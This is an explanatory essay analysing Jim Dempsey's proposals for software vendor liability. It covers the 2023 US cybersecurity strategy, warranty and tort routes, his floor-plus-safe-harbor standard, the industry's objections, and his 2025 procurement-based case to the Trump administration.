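# Jim Dempsey on making software vendors liable for insecure products after the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy

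## The 2023 strategy and the legal routes to vendor liability

Software liability law determines who pays when a flaw in a program lets an attacker steal data, halt a business or lock its files for ransom. In the United States, the user nearly always pays. The vendor, the company that develops the software and sells or licenses it, usually puts a disclaimer in the contract, refusing responsibility for losses its product causes. Lawyers have long debated changing this. The oldest of the 123 writings surveyed in *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) dates from 1967.

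On March 2, 2023, the Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed legislation to make software vendors liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. Jim Dempsey welcomed the proposal that afternoon in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (2023). Dempsey lectures at UC Berkeley's law school, advises a Stanford program on technology and governance, and co-wrote the book *Cybersecurity Law Fundamentals*. In January 2024 he published a paper that compared the legal routes to vendor liability and proposed a standard of his own.

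### How disclaimers leave the loss with users

In Dark Reading's *Software Security* (2024), a trade-press article published in May, Dempsey quoted the license for his own laptop's Microsoft operating system as an example of a disclaimer. Microsoft (2024) states in the Windows license that the software "is licensed, not sold." The company promises that Windows will work substantially as its accompanying materials describe, for one year if it came from Microsoft or 90 days if it came from a device maker. Microsoft excludes all implied warranties, the promises of basic quality that the law otherwise reads into a sale. If Windows does not work as promised, Microsoft or the device maker chooses whether to repair it, replace it or refund the price. The customer cannot recover anything else, including lost profits, "under any theory," even if Microsoft "knew or should have known about the possibility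 of the damages." Where local law overrides that exclusion, the customer can recover at most the price paid, or $50 for a free copy.

Suppose ransomware enters a small firm through a flaw in Windows and the firm loses a week of business. Under these terms, it can hope to recover only what it paid for Windows. Large organizations that buy under volume agreements have separate terms, so this license is better evidence about consumers and small firms than about hospitals or power companies. Dempsey went further, telling Dark Reading that almost all developers use their licenses, contracts or terms of service to disavow liability for flaws.

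The same article illustrates the sums at stake with MOVEit, a file-transfer program that attackers exploited to breach more than 600 organizations and take the personal information of more than 40 million people. Its maker, Progress Software, said in a securities filing that it intended to collect its full $15 million of cyber insurance. By May 2024 the company had not had to cover its customers' losses, though it faced a class action for negligence and breach of contract. Attorneys interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Software Maker Liability Is Elusive Target of US Cyber Plan* (2023) explained that victims usually sue the organization that held their data, while software vendors limit their own liability by contract.

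### The strategy's argument

The White House treated insecure software as a market failure. A vendor that skips testing saves money and ships sooner, and the customer bears the loss if an attacker later finds the flaw. Customers could punish such a vendor only if they could tell secure software from insecure software before buying it. Hamin and colleagues report that proponents of liability think customers are badly placed to do that. The White House concluded that markets "often reward" companies that introduce vulnerable products. Vendors also use their market position "to fully disclaim liability by contract," which removes another reason to test.

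Dempsey reduced the remedy to a ban on contract terms that disclaim liability, a standard of care, and a safe harbor. A standard of care is the level of precaution the law requires, and a company that falls below it and causes harm is liable. A safe harbor shields a vendor from liability if it followed specified good practices.

Dempsey's summary is somewhat broader than the strategy itself. The White House wanted to stop "manufacturers and software publishers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract." Under that wording, a small vendor could presumably still disclaim liability, and a dominant one might still cap what it owes. The strategy called for higher standards of care "in specific high-risk scenarios," although it also referred to a general duty of care toward consumers, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure. The safe harbor would draw on current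 good practice, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) Secure Software Development Framework, and would be revised as tools improve. The strategy acknowledged that even the most advanced security programs cannot prevent every vulnerability (a specific flaw in a specific product that an attacker can exploit). Dempsey read all this as a demand for reasonable rather than perfect security.

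In Pell and Dempsey's *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (2024), a podcast interview, Dempsey estimated that about 80 percent of the strategy continued policy from the Obama and first Trump administrations, but liability was one of the few sharp changes.

### The Buick analogy

In 2023 Dempsey defended that shift by comparing software with cars. Early car makers also denied responsibility for flaws. They argued that drivers could not sue them because drivers bought from dealers and so had no contract with the manufacturer, a link lawyers call "privity of contract." They also argued that they had only assembled the car and had not made its wheels or brakes. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, rejected those arguments in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company*, a case about a faulty wheel made by another firm. He held that Buick could not sell a finished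 car until it had put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests." Dempsey sees the software vendor as being in Buick's position, because it knows what went into the product and controls how its staff build it, while the user can do neither. The White House used similar reasoning when it placed responsibility on the company that ships a commercial product rather than on the open-source developer of a component inside it.

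The analogy works well for who is best placed to prevent the harm, but less well for the kind of harm. Donald MacPherson was injured when the wheel collapsed and threw him from his car, and Cardozo tied the manufacturer's duty to products that endanger "life and limb." Insecure software can injure people too, through a medical device for example, but most of the losses are financial, such as downtime, ransom payments, and the cost of cleaning up after a breach. Under American tort law, financial losses are much harder to recover than losses from physical injury.

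Software also differs from the Buick case in that users have a contract with the vendor. Cardozo let MacPherson sue Buick without one, but a Windows user's contract contains disclaimers that block the claim. Courts threw out such disclaimers for physical products well after the 1916 MacPherson decision, during what *How Should AI Liability Work*, a newsletter essay, calls the strict liability revolution. Dempsey therefore needs those later cases as his precedent on disclaimers.

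In Just Security in 2023, several long-standing supporters of software liability questioned the comparison with cars on other grounds. They argued that car makers are few and rich and build products from largely standardized components, while countless software developers, many with little money, make everything from medical devices to video games. Fear of "instant business-sinking liability for any bug", they said, would keep a talented novice out of the games market. But this was an objection to strict liability, under which a company pays no matter how careful it was. Dempsey did not propose strict liability, and Cardozo had not imposed it. Cardozo wrote that the duty to inspect varies with the nature of the thing and grows with the probability of danger. Under that standard, the maker of a game would owe less care than the maker of a heart monitor.

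The same writers make a point about components that is harder to answer. They describe an application of 1,000 lines that relied on pandas, an open-source library of more than a million lines. Buick could check a wheel with ordinary and simple tests, but nobody can review a million lines of borrowed code that way, and a rule that required it would turn a small project into a huge one. Dempsey did not say in 2023 how much inspection would be reasonable, but he suggested that lessons from other industries might help define the standard.

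### Warranty

By January 2024, Dempsey had examined warranty, negligence, products liability and certification in detail as starting points for software liability. He concluded in *Standards for Software Liability* that any of them would need legislation.

Warranty is the oldest of these legal routes. When a merchant sells goods, the law implies a promise, called the implied warranty of merchantability, that the goods are what they are supposed to be and work as they should. If the merchant says the goods suit a particular purpose, the law also implies a promise that they do. Both promises appear in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that every state except Louisiana has adopted.

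Article 2 covers sales of goods, but most vendors license their software or provide it online as a service. In the Pell and Dempsey interview, Dempsey said that the article does not reach licenses. Some courts have nevertheless applied it to software. In *Rottner v. AVG*, a customer sued over PC TuneUp, a maintenance program that came with a license agreement, and AVG argued that the program was not a "good." *Warranty Disclaimer in PC TuneUp's EULA Fails* (2013) reports that the court found no contract for services, because AVG had not designed the software to the customer's specifications. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, cites other cases in which courts applied the Code to software. The customers in those cases gained little, because the courts then enforced the vendors' limits on liability.

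The disclaimer is therefore the stronger barrier. The Code lets a merchant disclaim the implied warranties with phrases such as "as is" or "with all faults." Massachusetts forbids this for consumer products, and the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 bars a company that gives consumers a written warranty from disclaiming the implied ones. But these laws protect consumers, and Dempsey thinks business customers currently bear most of the cost of insecure software.

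A vendor can sometimes use its license agreement to avoid a state's law as well. Rottner wanted the court to apply Massachusetts law, but the court followed the license agreement and applied Delaware law, which permits disclaimers. It therefore dismissed the implied warranty claim, according to a post on LexBlog. The express warranty claim survived because the court treated AVG's statements about what the program would do as promises. Musser thinks few vendors are foolish enough to make such promises about security.

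To make vendors liable under warranty law, Congress would have to attach warranties to software, whether it is a good or a service, sold or licensed, and forbid vendors from disclaiming them. Judges and juries would still have to decide what merchantable software is, and Dempsey told Pell that "no one really knows what that means."

### Negligence, products liability and the economic loss rule

A customer with no claim under the contract may sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs that applies whether or not the parties have a contract. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars recovery for purely financial harm without injury or property damage. Musser reports that courts have allowed suits over physical injuries in two cases, one involving a heart monitor that malfunctioned and burned a patient's heart and the other a truck that stalled in an open intersection because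 of a computer chip. The rule usually bars claims when faulty software shuts down a company's computers, deletes its files or exposes its data.

Judges justify the rule differently depending on who is suing. When the plaintiff is a stranger to the defendant, they worry that one careless act could lead to unlimited claims. That worry is realistic for software. Musser puts the losses from a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 at roughly $10 billion. According to an essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, four companies hold more than half of the market for endpoint protection, CrowdStrike's line of business. If a judgment ruined one of them, its other customers could not easily replace it.

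The usual justification between parties to a contract is that they should bargain over remedies in advance. This is much less persuasive when a customer clicks to accept standard terms without bargaining.

The economic loss rule varies by state. In litigation over the data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court reviewed the law of eleven states and found that in six the rule did not bar the claims on its face. Courts also relax the rule for professional malpractice. But a customer who gets past it still faces the vendor's disclaimer, which courts routinely enforce even when the customer had no say in the wording. Musser observes that Dempsey's 2024 paper mentions only "in passing" the need to abolish the rule for software. That change deserves more attention, because without it neither negligence nor products liability would cover the ordinary losses that prompted the debate.

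Trey Herr and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, have argued for negligence. The injured customer would have to prove that the vendor owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. Negligence is appealing because a court can fit the duty to the product, the user and the danger. Today, such a claim is hindered by the disclaimer, the economic loss rule and the lack of any accepted measure of careful development. The Just Security writers add that little evidence connects particular security practices with less harm, so companies can supply evidence that suits them. As Dempsey describes the Atlantic Council proposal, Congress would have to create a right to sue or give a federal regulator power to enforce the duty. Private suits would also need relief from disclaimers and the economic loss rule.

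Chinmayi Sharma and Ben Zipursky of Fordham Law School prefer products liability, and the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) lists better incentives for security among the advantages they see in it. They focus on design defects, which are flaws that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided and that leave the product unreasonably dangerous. The court examines the product itself, so nobody has to reconstruct from emails and chat messages who made the bad decision. Dempsey credits the two scholars with that insight.

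However, courts disagree about whether software is a product. A third party's crime also typically causes the loss, and courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* gives this and the difficulty of applying design-defect principles to complex devices as reasons many commentators have been skeptical. Congress would therefore have to classify software as a product, allow recovery for financial loss, override disclaimers, and establish that an attacker's crime does not by itself excuse the vendor.

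Hamin and colleagues found little sign of consensus in the literature they surveyed on whether to use negligence or products liability. Dempsey cares less about the choice than most participants in the debate, since both depend on the word "reasonable."

### Certification

Under certification, the vendor or an outside body declares that the software meets a stated standard, and liability can follow if the declaration is false. Dempsey described the European version in January 2024 as voluntary and still too complicated for American tastes. Companies that sell software to the US government already have to make such attestations, and a false one can bring penalties under the False Claims Act. Private buyers have no equivalent statute, and a disclaimer would defeat an ordinary contract claim. For certification to help them, Congress would have to extend the duty beyond government sales and back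 it with a penalty or a right to sue that no contract could waive. Another Lawfare essay favors expanding the federal scheme over any use of tort. Dempsey asks what exactly the vendor would be certifying under that approach.

### Legislation or common law

Dempsey opposes having Congress only remove the disclaimers and leave the rest to judges, as happened with cars, mainly because it would take too long. Fifty years passed between Cardozo's ruling and the 1966 act under which the government began setting safety standards for motor vehicles, and he does not think cybersecurity can wait for decades. Litigation is also expensive, and he would rather companies spend the money on engineers than on lawyers and discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Juries also don't explain their verdicts. On the form he describes, jurors answer yes or no to whether the product was unreasonably dangerous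 and fill in a sum, so other vendors learn very little about what to build.

There is also a good case for relying on judges. Hamin and colleagues point out that judges can measure each case against current practice, while a written standard becomes outdated. Judges can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. Hamin and colleagues cite *T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which a court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, even though most of the trade did without them. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that products liability can adapt to an even newer technology. Dempsey's own favorite precedent is a common-law decision that, by his account, led to a series of legal reforms across the country.

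Dempsey's complaint that juries don't explain their verdicts is partly fair, but appellate judges do explain their decisions, which is why lawyers still read Cardozo. He has also shown more faith in juries since. *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2025) defends a test of readily available alternatives on the ground that ordinary jurors apply it every day in product liability cases. His argument about delay is stronger. Courts could have discarded the disclaimer and the economic loss rule during decades of software disputes, but they have mostly enforced both. That is a strong reason for Congress to remove those barriers. The flexibility of the common law counts for more on the separate question of whether Congress should also write the standard of care.

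Musser thinks people in the debate have focused too much on defining reasonable care and too little on deciding to whom vendors owe a duty. A narrower duty would reduce the number of claims and some of the pressure to define "reasonable" precisely, but courts would still have to judge the software in the remaining claims. Dempsey told Pell that no one expects a perfectly safe car or lawnmower, and that a perfectly secure program, if anyone could build one, would be too expensive and unusable. He told The Record that people still disagree about "how to define a reasonably secure software product." He argues that warranty, negligence, products liability and certification all require someone to decide how secure software must be.

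## Dempsey's 2024 proposal for a legal standard of software security

Dempsey answers that question in three parts in his January 2024 paper. A vendor would be liable almost automatically if attackers exploited a well-known error on an official list. Courts would judge other flaws by the design-defect test from products liability law. A vendor that had followed sound development practices would not be liable for hard-to-detect flaws. Dempsey writes on Stanford's page for the paper that he aims to answer the criticism that software security depends on context, to keep litigation cheap, and to give vendors a reason to improve.

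### Why existing frameworks would not work as law

In many industries, a technical rule also serves as the legal standard of care. Trade associations write most American building codes, and cities and counties then make them law. When he and Pell were interviewed, Dempsey also mentioned rules that require a lawnmower's blade to stop within three seconds and set a minimum boiling point for a fluid used in cars. Engineers can test products against rules like these.

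Dempsey found little of the kind for software. Under the NIST framework, the proposed basis for the 2023 strategy's safe harbor, a developer identifies its risks, sets security requirements to match, and documents what it did. A developer that understates its risks can choose weak protections and still comply. Developers are also supposed to follow all "appropriate" secure coding practices, but they decide which practices are appropriate. Dempsey had the same complaint about guidance from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which recommended regular meetings with company executives. He did not fault NIST, which never meant its framework to be a legal standard.

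Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, came to the same view in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2024). He found that the framework collects good practices without making any of them mandatory or setting a deadline for vendors to fix flaws. He called it "quite nonsensical" to use NIST's frameworks as a threshold for liability. Ohio has done something close to that since 2018, giving businesses a defense against data-breach suits if their security programs reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework. That document has no minimum requirements, and organizations set their own deadlines for fixing known flaws.

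### The floor

Dempsey wanted the legal minimum, which he called the floor, to describe the product rather than how it was developed. He based it on the distinction between vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a single product, and weaknesses, which are the types of error that cause vulnerabilities in many products. Hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities were known, and he estimated that the total was growing by 25,000 a year. But MITRE, a research organization that works mainly for the federal government, had traced them to a much smaller set of weaknesses, with 934 on its list at the time.

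Some of these are elementary. One is shipping every copy of a product with the same default password. Another is path traversal, in which a program accepts a doctored file path and opens files it should protect. A third is buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more input than it has set aside memory for, and an attacker uses the excess to insert malicious code. In 2023 CISA identified the weakness behind each of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often.

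MITRE counted 15 software weaknesses that were on every one of its annual lists of the 25 most dangerous from 2019 to 2023. This is good evidence against the objection that software changes too fast for any list to stay useful. But the persistence of these weaknesses could also mean that vendors can't easily avoid them.

CISA would take public comment and then list the weaknesses concrete enough to state as rules. Dempsey guessed that the list would have a few dozen entries, or perhaps a hundred. He expected companies to press for a weaker list and hoped CISA would resist. Livesay (2024), in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*, quoted the paper as calling for legislation carried out "by regulatory action," but CISA would only write the rules, and injured customers would enforce them in court.

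If a product had a listed weakness, liability would be "almost per se," meaning that the vendor could not defend itself by showing it had been careful. Musser describes this part of the proposal as strict liability. It is stricter than the reasonable care standard Dempsey called for in his 2023 essay, but he would apply it only to errors he thinks no careful vendor makes. He took the idea partly from Derek Bambauer, a law professor who had argued that regulation of critical infrastructure should begin with blunders such as allowing "12345" as a password.

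### Design defects and the safe harbor

Programmers in a working group that Dempsey helped to run told him repeatedly that no list could cover everything that goes wrong in software. Tort law already treats technical standards for other products as incomplete. Breaking a standard is evidence of a defect, but a manufacturer that meets every standard can still lose if it missed a danger it should have found. Dempsey had made a similar point to The Record about a proposal by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body created by Congress, to protect companies that patch known vulnerabilities. He thought vendors should also be liable for unknown vulnerabilities that reasonable coding would have avoided.

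For flaws above the floor, the customer would therefore have to prove a design defect, including that the safer design would have cost little more. Courts would decide this case by case, which brings back the slow litigation and unexplained jury verdicts that Dempsey had criticized. He told Pell he could see "no way around that." The floor would at least keep the most familiar errors out of such trials.

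The safe harbor would limit a careful vendor's liability under this test if the vendor followed specified practices. Dempsey's examples include fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to see whether it breaks, and static analysis, which uses a tool to search the code for errors. The vendor would also keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components it took from others. The NIST framework already mentions such practices, but Dempsey thought it would have to be more precise before it could be used for the safe harbor, and he praised Microsoft's stricter in-house guide. Industry could draft the requirements and a government agency could approve them, as happens with security standards for the electric grid.

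Dempsey had criticized process rules because a company can follow them all and still produce bad software. He accepts them here because they would excuse only flaws above the floor. But he doesn't make clear whether following the practices is enough to earn protection or whether the flaw must also have been hard to detect. If the practices are enough, a vendor could avoid paying for an obvious flaw that CISA had left off the list. If not, the two sides will need experts to argue over how hard the flaw was to detect, and the safe harbor will prevent much less litigation.

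### Who could sue, and for what

Dempsey intended the standard mainly for private lawsuits between businesses, and he doubted that any regulator had the expertise and resources to enforce it. Customers could sue only when an attacker had exploited the flaw and caused them harm that the law recognizes. He called this restriction "a big give to industry." Some members of his working group wanted liability for every flaw, but he feared that this would attract the software equivalent of patent trolls, who would search products for errors and demand money even when nobody had lost anything. Many flaws are also harmless because of how customers configure or use the product.

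Dempsey's rule also leaves out some costs. In 2021 researchers found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that as many as 93 percent of cloud servers used at the time. Musser notes that one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Under the rule, an organization that did such work before any attacker reached its systems would recover nothing, even if the developer had been careless.

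### The MOVEit breach under the proposal

The attackers who breached the file-transfer program MOVEit used SQL injection. They sent MOVEit text that its database ran as commands. Programmers have known for many years that keeping user input separate from commands prevents this. SQL injection is one of the recurring weaknesses MITRE has identified, and it would be an obvious candidate for the floor.

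If Dempsey's law had been in force with SQL injection on the list, Progress Software would have had to pay any customer who proved that the product contained the weakness, that attackers exploited it, and that this caused the customer's losses. The company could not have relied on its disclaimer or argued that it had tested the program thoroughly, because the safe harbor would not cover flaws on the list. It is less clear what the 40 million people whose data the attackers took could have claimed. Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter article, lists the definition of actionable damage and the treatment of software already in use among the proposal's unresolved questions.

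Suppose instead that MOVEit had checked a user's permissions on its web page but not when another program requested the same file. Suppose also that CISA had left this error off the list because the right checks differ between products. Customers would then have to prove a design defect. They would have a good case, since the program already contained the check and Progress only had to apply it in both places. Progress would pay unless it qualified for the safe harbor.

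In a third version, also hypothetical, the program sends a file to the wrong person only if someone uploads it in the same fraction of a second that an administrator changes its permissions. Progress has done all the required testing without finding the flaw. An attacker finds it and steals the files. Even if a small change to the code would have prevented the theft, the safe harbor would protect Progress, and the customers would bear the loss, as they do today.

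In the first version, if 600 organizations had each proved losses of only $100,000, Progress would have owed $60 million, four times its cyber insurance. Dempsey says liability should not be unlimited, but his safe harbor limits which flaws a vendor pays for without capping the damages. According to an essay in Lawfare, New York's highest court dismissed a blackout suit against the utility Con Edison partly to keep liability "to a controllable degree." The essay suggests a cap as one solution. Congress could add one to Dempsey's proposal without changing the standard of care.

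### Whether an agency could write the rules

Jeff Williams doubts that Dempsey's floor is workable. He helped create a well-known list of the top ten security risks in web applications, which Dempsey's paper cites as a possible source of rules. Resilient Cyber reports that Williams replied that every type of vulnerability has instances ranging "from completely obvious to insanely complex," and that it is hard to blame a developer for the complex ones. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog added that a vendor can know what an error looks like without being able to find every occurrence of it.

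Dempsey would answer that CISA should choose only concrete weaknesses. That works for default passwords, since a vendor always knows whether it has shipped one. It works less well for his own examples of path traversal and buffer overflows, which can go unnoticed deep in a large program. CISA could write narrower rules, such as listing SQL injection only where a program passes text from a login form straight to its database, but more cases would then go to the expensive defect test.

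Choi's history of NIST helps show which parts of the plan are realistic. In the 1980s the agency published standards for planning and testing software, but commercial vendors that ignored them produced better and cheaper programs. NIST had much more success with encryption, where a standard covers a single mathematical function and anyone can check whether a program performs it correctly. A ban on default passwords is similarly narrow. The safe harbor is much more like the standards that failed, because it requires an agency to say how much testing is enough for every kind of software. Choi suspects that software may have no single standard of reasonable care. If so, the safe harbor will be either vague or a poor fit for many vendors.

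### Sharing the loss with users

Schneier (2024), a security technologist who has long favored software liability, welcomed Dempsey's plan in *On Software Liabilities*. He sorted the software flaws it covers into easy ones the vendor should have fixed, hard ones nobody could expect the vendor to find, and those in between, which he trusts courts to handle as they do in other fields. He observed that no restaurant can eliminate every risk of food poisoning, yet nobody concludes that restaurants should never be responsible for it.

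However, in a 2003 passage that he repeated in 2024, Schneier divided responsibility among the vendor, the attack tool's author, the attacker and the network's owner, who now bears the entire cost. Dempsey broadly agrees. According to the website Assured (2024), his paper calls for a fact-finding process to divide responsibility between vendor and user, with the user's share depending on negligence law and the rules of its industry. A customer that ignored a patch for months could therefore recover less, even for a flaw on the list. This is fair, but a case about the floor could still involve a long dispute over how the customer ran its network.

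### Why only security flaws?

Musser's main objection is that Dempsey and most other reformers would make vendors pay for vulnerabilities but not for other bugs that do the same damage. No attacker was involved when CrowdStrike's faulty update shut down computers, so the company would owe nothing under Dempsey's rule. Yet commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners, and the losses were about as large as those from NotPetya, a 2017 attack in which Russian-backed hackers hid malware in a Ukrainian company's accounting software. Musser says current proposals would expose the Ukrainian company to liability although it almost certainly could not have stopped the hackers. Dempsey's plan would probably be more lenient toward it, through the defect test or the safe harbor. But he has no equally good answer on CrowdStrike, because he writes that he wants liability for "especially consequential"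 flaws, and few flaws have had greater consequences than the one in CrowdStrike's update.

The boundary between bugs and vulnerabilities is also unclear. Some bugs become vulnerabilities only in certain configurations, or only after someone discovers how to exploit them. Dempsey's requirement of actual exploitation removes much of this uncertainty, since by the time of a trial an attacker has shown what the flaw allows. The requirement doesn't address harm caused by the patch itself. Intel fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to half, and a court dismissed the customers' negligence claims. Musser worries that liability for vulnerabilities alone would encourage vendors to rush out patches that create new bugs.

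Musser also finds the idea odd under tort doctrine. Courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime, and even more so when the first person would not be liable for causing the same harm directly. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a court did hold a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant, because the landlord had known of earlier assaults in the building and had stopped employing a doorman. Musser concludes that a duty to guard against hackers should likewise depend on how foreseeable the particular attack was. A fixed list would make some vendors spend money on flaws that nobody is likely to exploit, and would require too little of vendors that hold very sensitive data.

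The case arguably helps Dempsey as well. When CISA publishes the weaknesses that attackers routinely use, it puts vendors on notice, much as the earlier assaults put the landlord on notice. Requiring actual harm also limits wasted spending, since a vendor faces little risk of liability for a flaw that attackers are unlikely to use. Vendors with sensitive data would still face the defect test above the floor. Dempsey is asking Congress for a new law, so its awkward fit with older cases is not a strong reason to reject it. Excluding ordinary bugs is harder to defend, because Congress would be choosing to leave their victims uncompensated.

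Musser would cover those bugs and instead limit who can sue. Software developers would owe a duty like that of lawyers or accountants, who can be liable for malpractice when their carelessness costs a client money. Only customers with a contract or something close to one could recover damages. CrowdStrike's customers could sue over the outage, but not passengers whose flights were canceled because of it. Organizations that used MOVEit could sue over the MOVEit breach, but most of the people whose data they stored could not.

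Dempsey would give up relatively little by accepting that limit, since he expects most suits to come from business customers. He would lose more in the certainty he wants from the floor, because a malpractice case depends on whether the developer worked as a competent professional would. Courts would again have to examine the developer's process, without an agreed measure of competence.

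## Industry objections and Dempsey's smaller steps, 2024 to 2026

Software companies object to vendor liability no matter how Congress might word the standard. *The struggle for software liability*, a late 2024 news feature in The Record, sets out their arguments alongside replies from Dempsey, Chinmayi Sharma and Trey Herr.

### The industry's objections

Henry Young, a policy director at the software trade group BSA, argued that the more time companies spend thinking about liability, the less they may spend on more valuable work. Sharma replied that cars have survived both government regulation and lawsuits. That answers the fear that liability would ruin the industry, but not Young's concern that it could divert resources. Dempsey shares that concern, which is partly why he proposed a safe harbor and limited liability to cases of actual harm.

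Steven Lipner makes Young's argument in more detail. He created the Microsoft security guide that Dempsey praised as a model for the safe harbor, and he now runs SAFECode, an industry nonprofit. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (Lipner, 2024), he predicts a huge number of lawsuits because even the best software contains undiscovered flaws, and after an attack a customer can always present one as proof that the vendor skipped a required practice. Vendors would spend money on expert witnesses and defensive paperwork even if courts dismissed most of the suits.

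This is a serious problem for the safe harbor but less so for the floor. Lipner accepts that a floor could cover default passwords, software that nobody can update, and home-made encryption. But he doubts that such a short list would help users much, since a product could satisfy it and still be "woefully vulnerable."

The industry also says liability is unnecessary because customers already punish bad vendors. Herr cited as counterexamples a couple of providers of VPNs, the software that lets staff connect to an employer's network from outside. According to The Record, even incidents as large as the CrowdStrike outage rarely change what companies do or what customers buy for long. Dempsey later pointed out that 21 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list had also been on the 2023 list. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because MITRE ranks weaknesses against each other, and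 the list could look much the same if all of them had become rarer.

Companies defend their disclaimers by saying that customers can negotiate better terms. Experts told The Record that few customers have any leverage over the software giants or know enough about security to make demands. Dempsey wrote in 2025 that even operators of critical infrastructure seem to have little power over the companies that make their control devices, or no incentive to use it. If they lack the incentive, more bargaining power won't help, because a utility that doesn't bear the full cost of a blackout has little reason to bargain hard over preventing one.

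Critics also call it unfair to punish a company when a criminal deliberately exploits a flaw in its software, since this kind of attack seldom happens with food or cars. That difference is real, but a vendor and an attacker can both be at fault. Many attackers are also abroad, where their victims can't realistically sue them, so blaming only the attacker leaves the customer to bear the losses.

The last of these objections is that phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, does more harm than bad code. Opponents of liability would prefer that the government encourage corporate boards to oversee security. None of the replies in The Record deals with phishing directly. Phishing may well be the bigger problem, but that is no reason to ignore SQL injection, and vendors can help limit phishing too. A stolen password is much less useful if the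 product also requires a second proof of identity, and Dempsey later added that feature to his list of what vendors should have to provide.

### Open-source developers and many courts

*Move Over, Software Developers*, a 2023 Techdirt essay, raises different worries. A regulator applies one set of criteria, but under a liability law many plaintiffs and courts would each interpret the rule in their own way. A safe harbor helps little if a company has to go through a lawsuit to find out whether it qualifies. Volunteers who write open-source software might stop contributing if users could sue them.

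The 2023 strategy already meant to spare volunteer developers. Techdirt's essay responds that the strategy's limit to developers "with market power" protects no one, because every developer has some. That reads the phrase very broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly exempting unpaid contributors. The objection about inconsistent courts is stronger. Dempsey's floor would give every court the same list, but above that floor, judges in different states could disagree for years about similar flaws.

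The essay also argues that software is a form of expression, so a law dictating how to write it would violate the First Amendment. Courts have recognized that code can be expressive. But Dempsey's rule would concern what happens when a customer runs the program, and the vendor could choose how to prevent the flaw. A court could still find a constitutional problem, more likely in the safe harbor, because it would reward particular ways of writing and testing code.

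### Attestation as an alternative

Lipner wanted to build on the attestation system President Biden began with a 2021 executive order. Companies selling software to the government would attest that they followed NIST's framework. If a product's flaws suggested otherwise, the government would audit the vendor. The government could not audit every vendor, but Lipner thought it could find good people to audit a sample, and that a few audits would make other vendors careful. He would extend the system to consumer software, critical infrastructure and connected devices, and make vendors publish their development processes in detail so that customers and researchers could compare them.

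His experience led him to reject Dempsey's more detailed safe harbor. The 2011 edition of the Microsoft guide lists 32 memory errors that developers had to fix if the 2008 version of Microsoft's programming tool reported them. Microsoft has since replaced that tool, and the list was never much use to companies with different tools or languages. A universal standard would need separate rules for every combination of tools and languages, and someone would have to keep them all current. The government had also tried from 2004 to include development processes in its product security evaluations, but gave up partly because it doubted it could find enough skilled evaluators.

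Lipner is persuasive on why the safe harbor would be hard to write. The weakness of his own plan is that it depends on the government's willingness to enforce it, whereas an injured customer with the right to sue doesn't need an agency's permission.

### The White House consultation

The Biden White House never chose between these approaches. Its Office of the National Cyber Director held a symposium with legal experts in April 2024, and a few weeks later BSA hosted officials from the office to hear the industry's side. Nick Leiserson, who worked on the policy at the office, told The Record that the legal experts had urged a tort-based system, while officials were considering "a more regulatory approach," at least for the standard of care. Sharma worried that the industry was gaining too much influence over the result, and Herr thought the White House was too willing to defer to companies.

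Officials expected to finish gathering views by the end of March 2025, but Biden left office in January without proposing a bill. Dempsey had not expected a quick result. He told Dark Reading in May 2024 that officials knew they needed legislation and "see this as a 10-year issue."

### Dempsey's case to the Trump administration

In February 2025 Dempsey published *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*. He conceded that one would normally assume Biden's proposal was dead. He still favored a liability law, but he argued that the new administration could improve software security without waiting for one, and that its own goals gave it reasons to. He noted that Trump's first administration had started some of the programs Biden finished, including one to make defense contractors keep their security promises.

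Dempsey's first argument was about China. The United States was on course to spend $5 billion replacing Chinese-made switches in its telephone networks, under laws Trump had signed. Yet Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into American carriers. It listened to live calls, took call records on perhaps millions of people, and got into the system that logs police requests for wiretaps. Dempsey saw no sign that the group had used back doors in Chinese equipment. The fault seemed to lie in the carriers' own products and practices.

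He therefore wanted limits on what critical infrastructure companies could buy. The government already issued one-year security directives to gas pipelines and railroads. When it next renewed them, it could bar those companies from buying new products that lacked available protections against certain kinds of flaw, after a transition that might be quite long. He suggested only a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inquiry into the software that telecom carriers depend on, and a review of existing standards for the power grid. These measures would apply to buyers and cause careless vendors to lose sales, but they would not compensate anyone for an attack.

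Dempsey's argument about waste concerned the government's own purchases. Agencies pay for flawed software and then pay again when someone exploits it. Biden's attestations were supposed to help, but vendors attested only to how they developed software, and in soft terms, such as encrypting sensitive data "to the extent practicable." Dempsey wanted them to attest to the product instead. A vendor would state that its software:

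- keeps user input out of database queries and operating system commands;
- has no default passwords;
- contains no vulnerabilities that attackers are already known to exploit, including in open-source components;
- supports multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that blunts phishing;
- can collect evidence of an intrusion.

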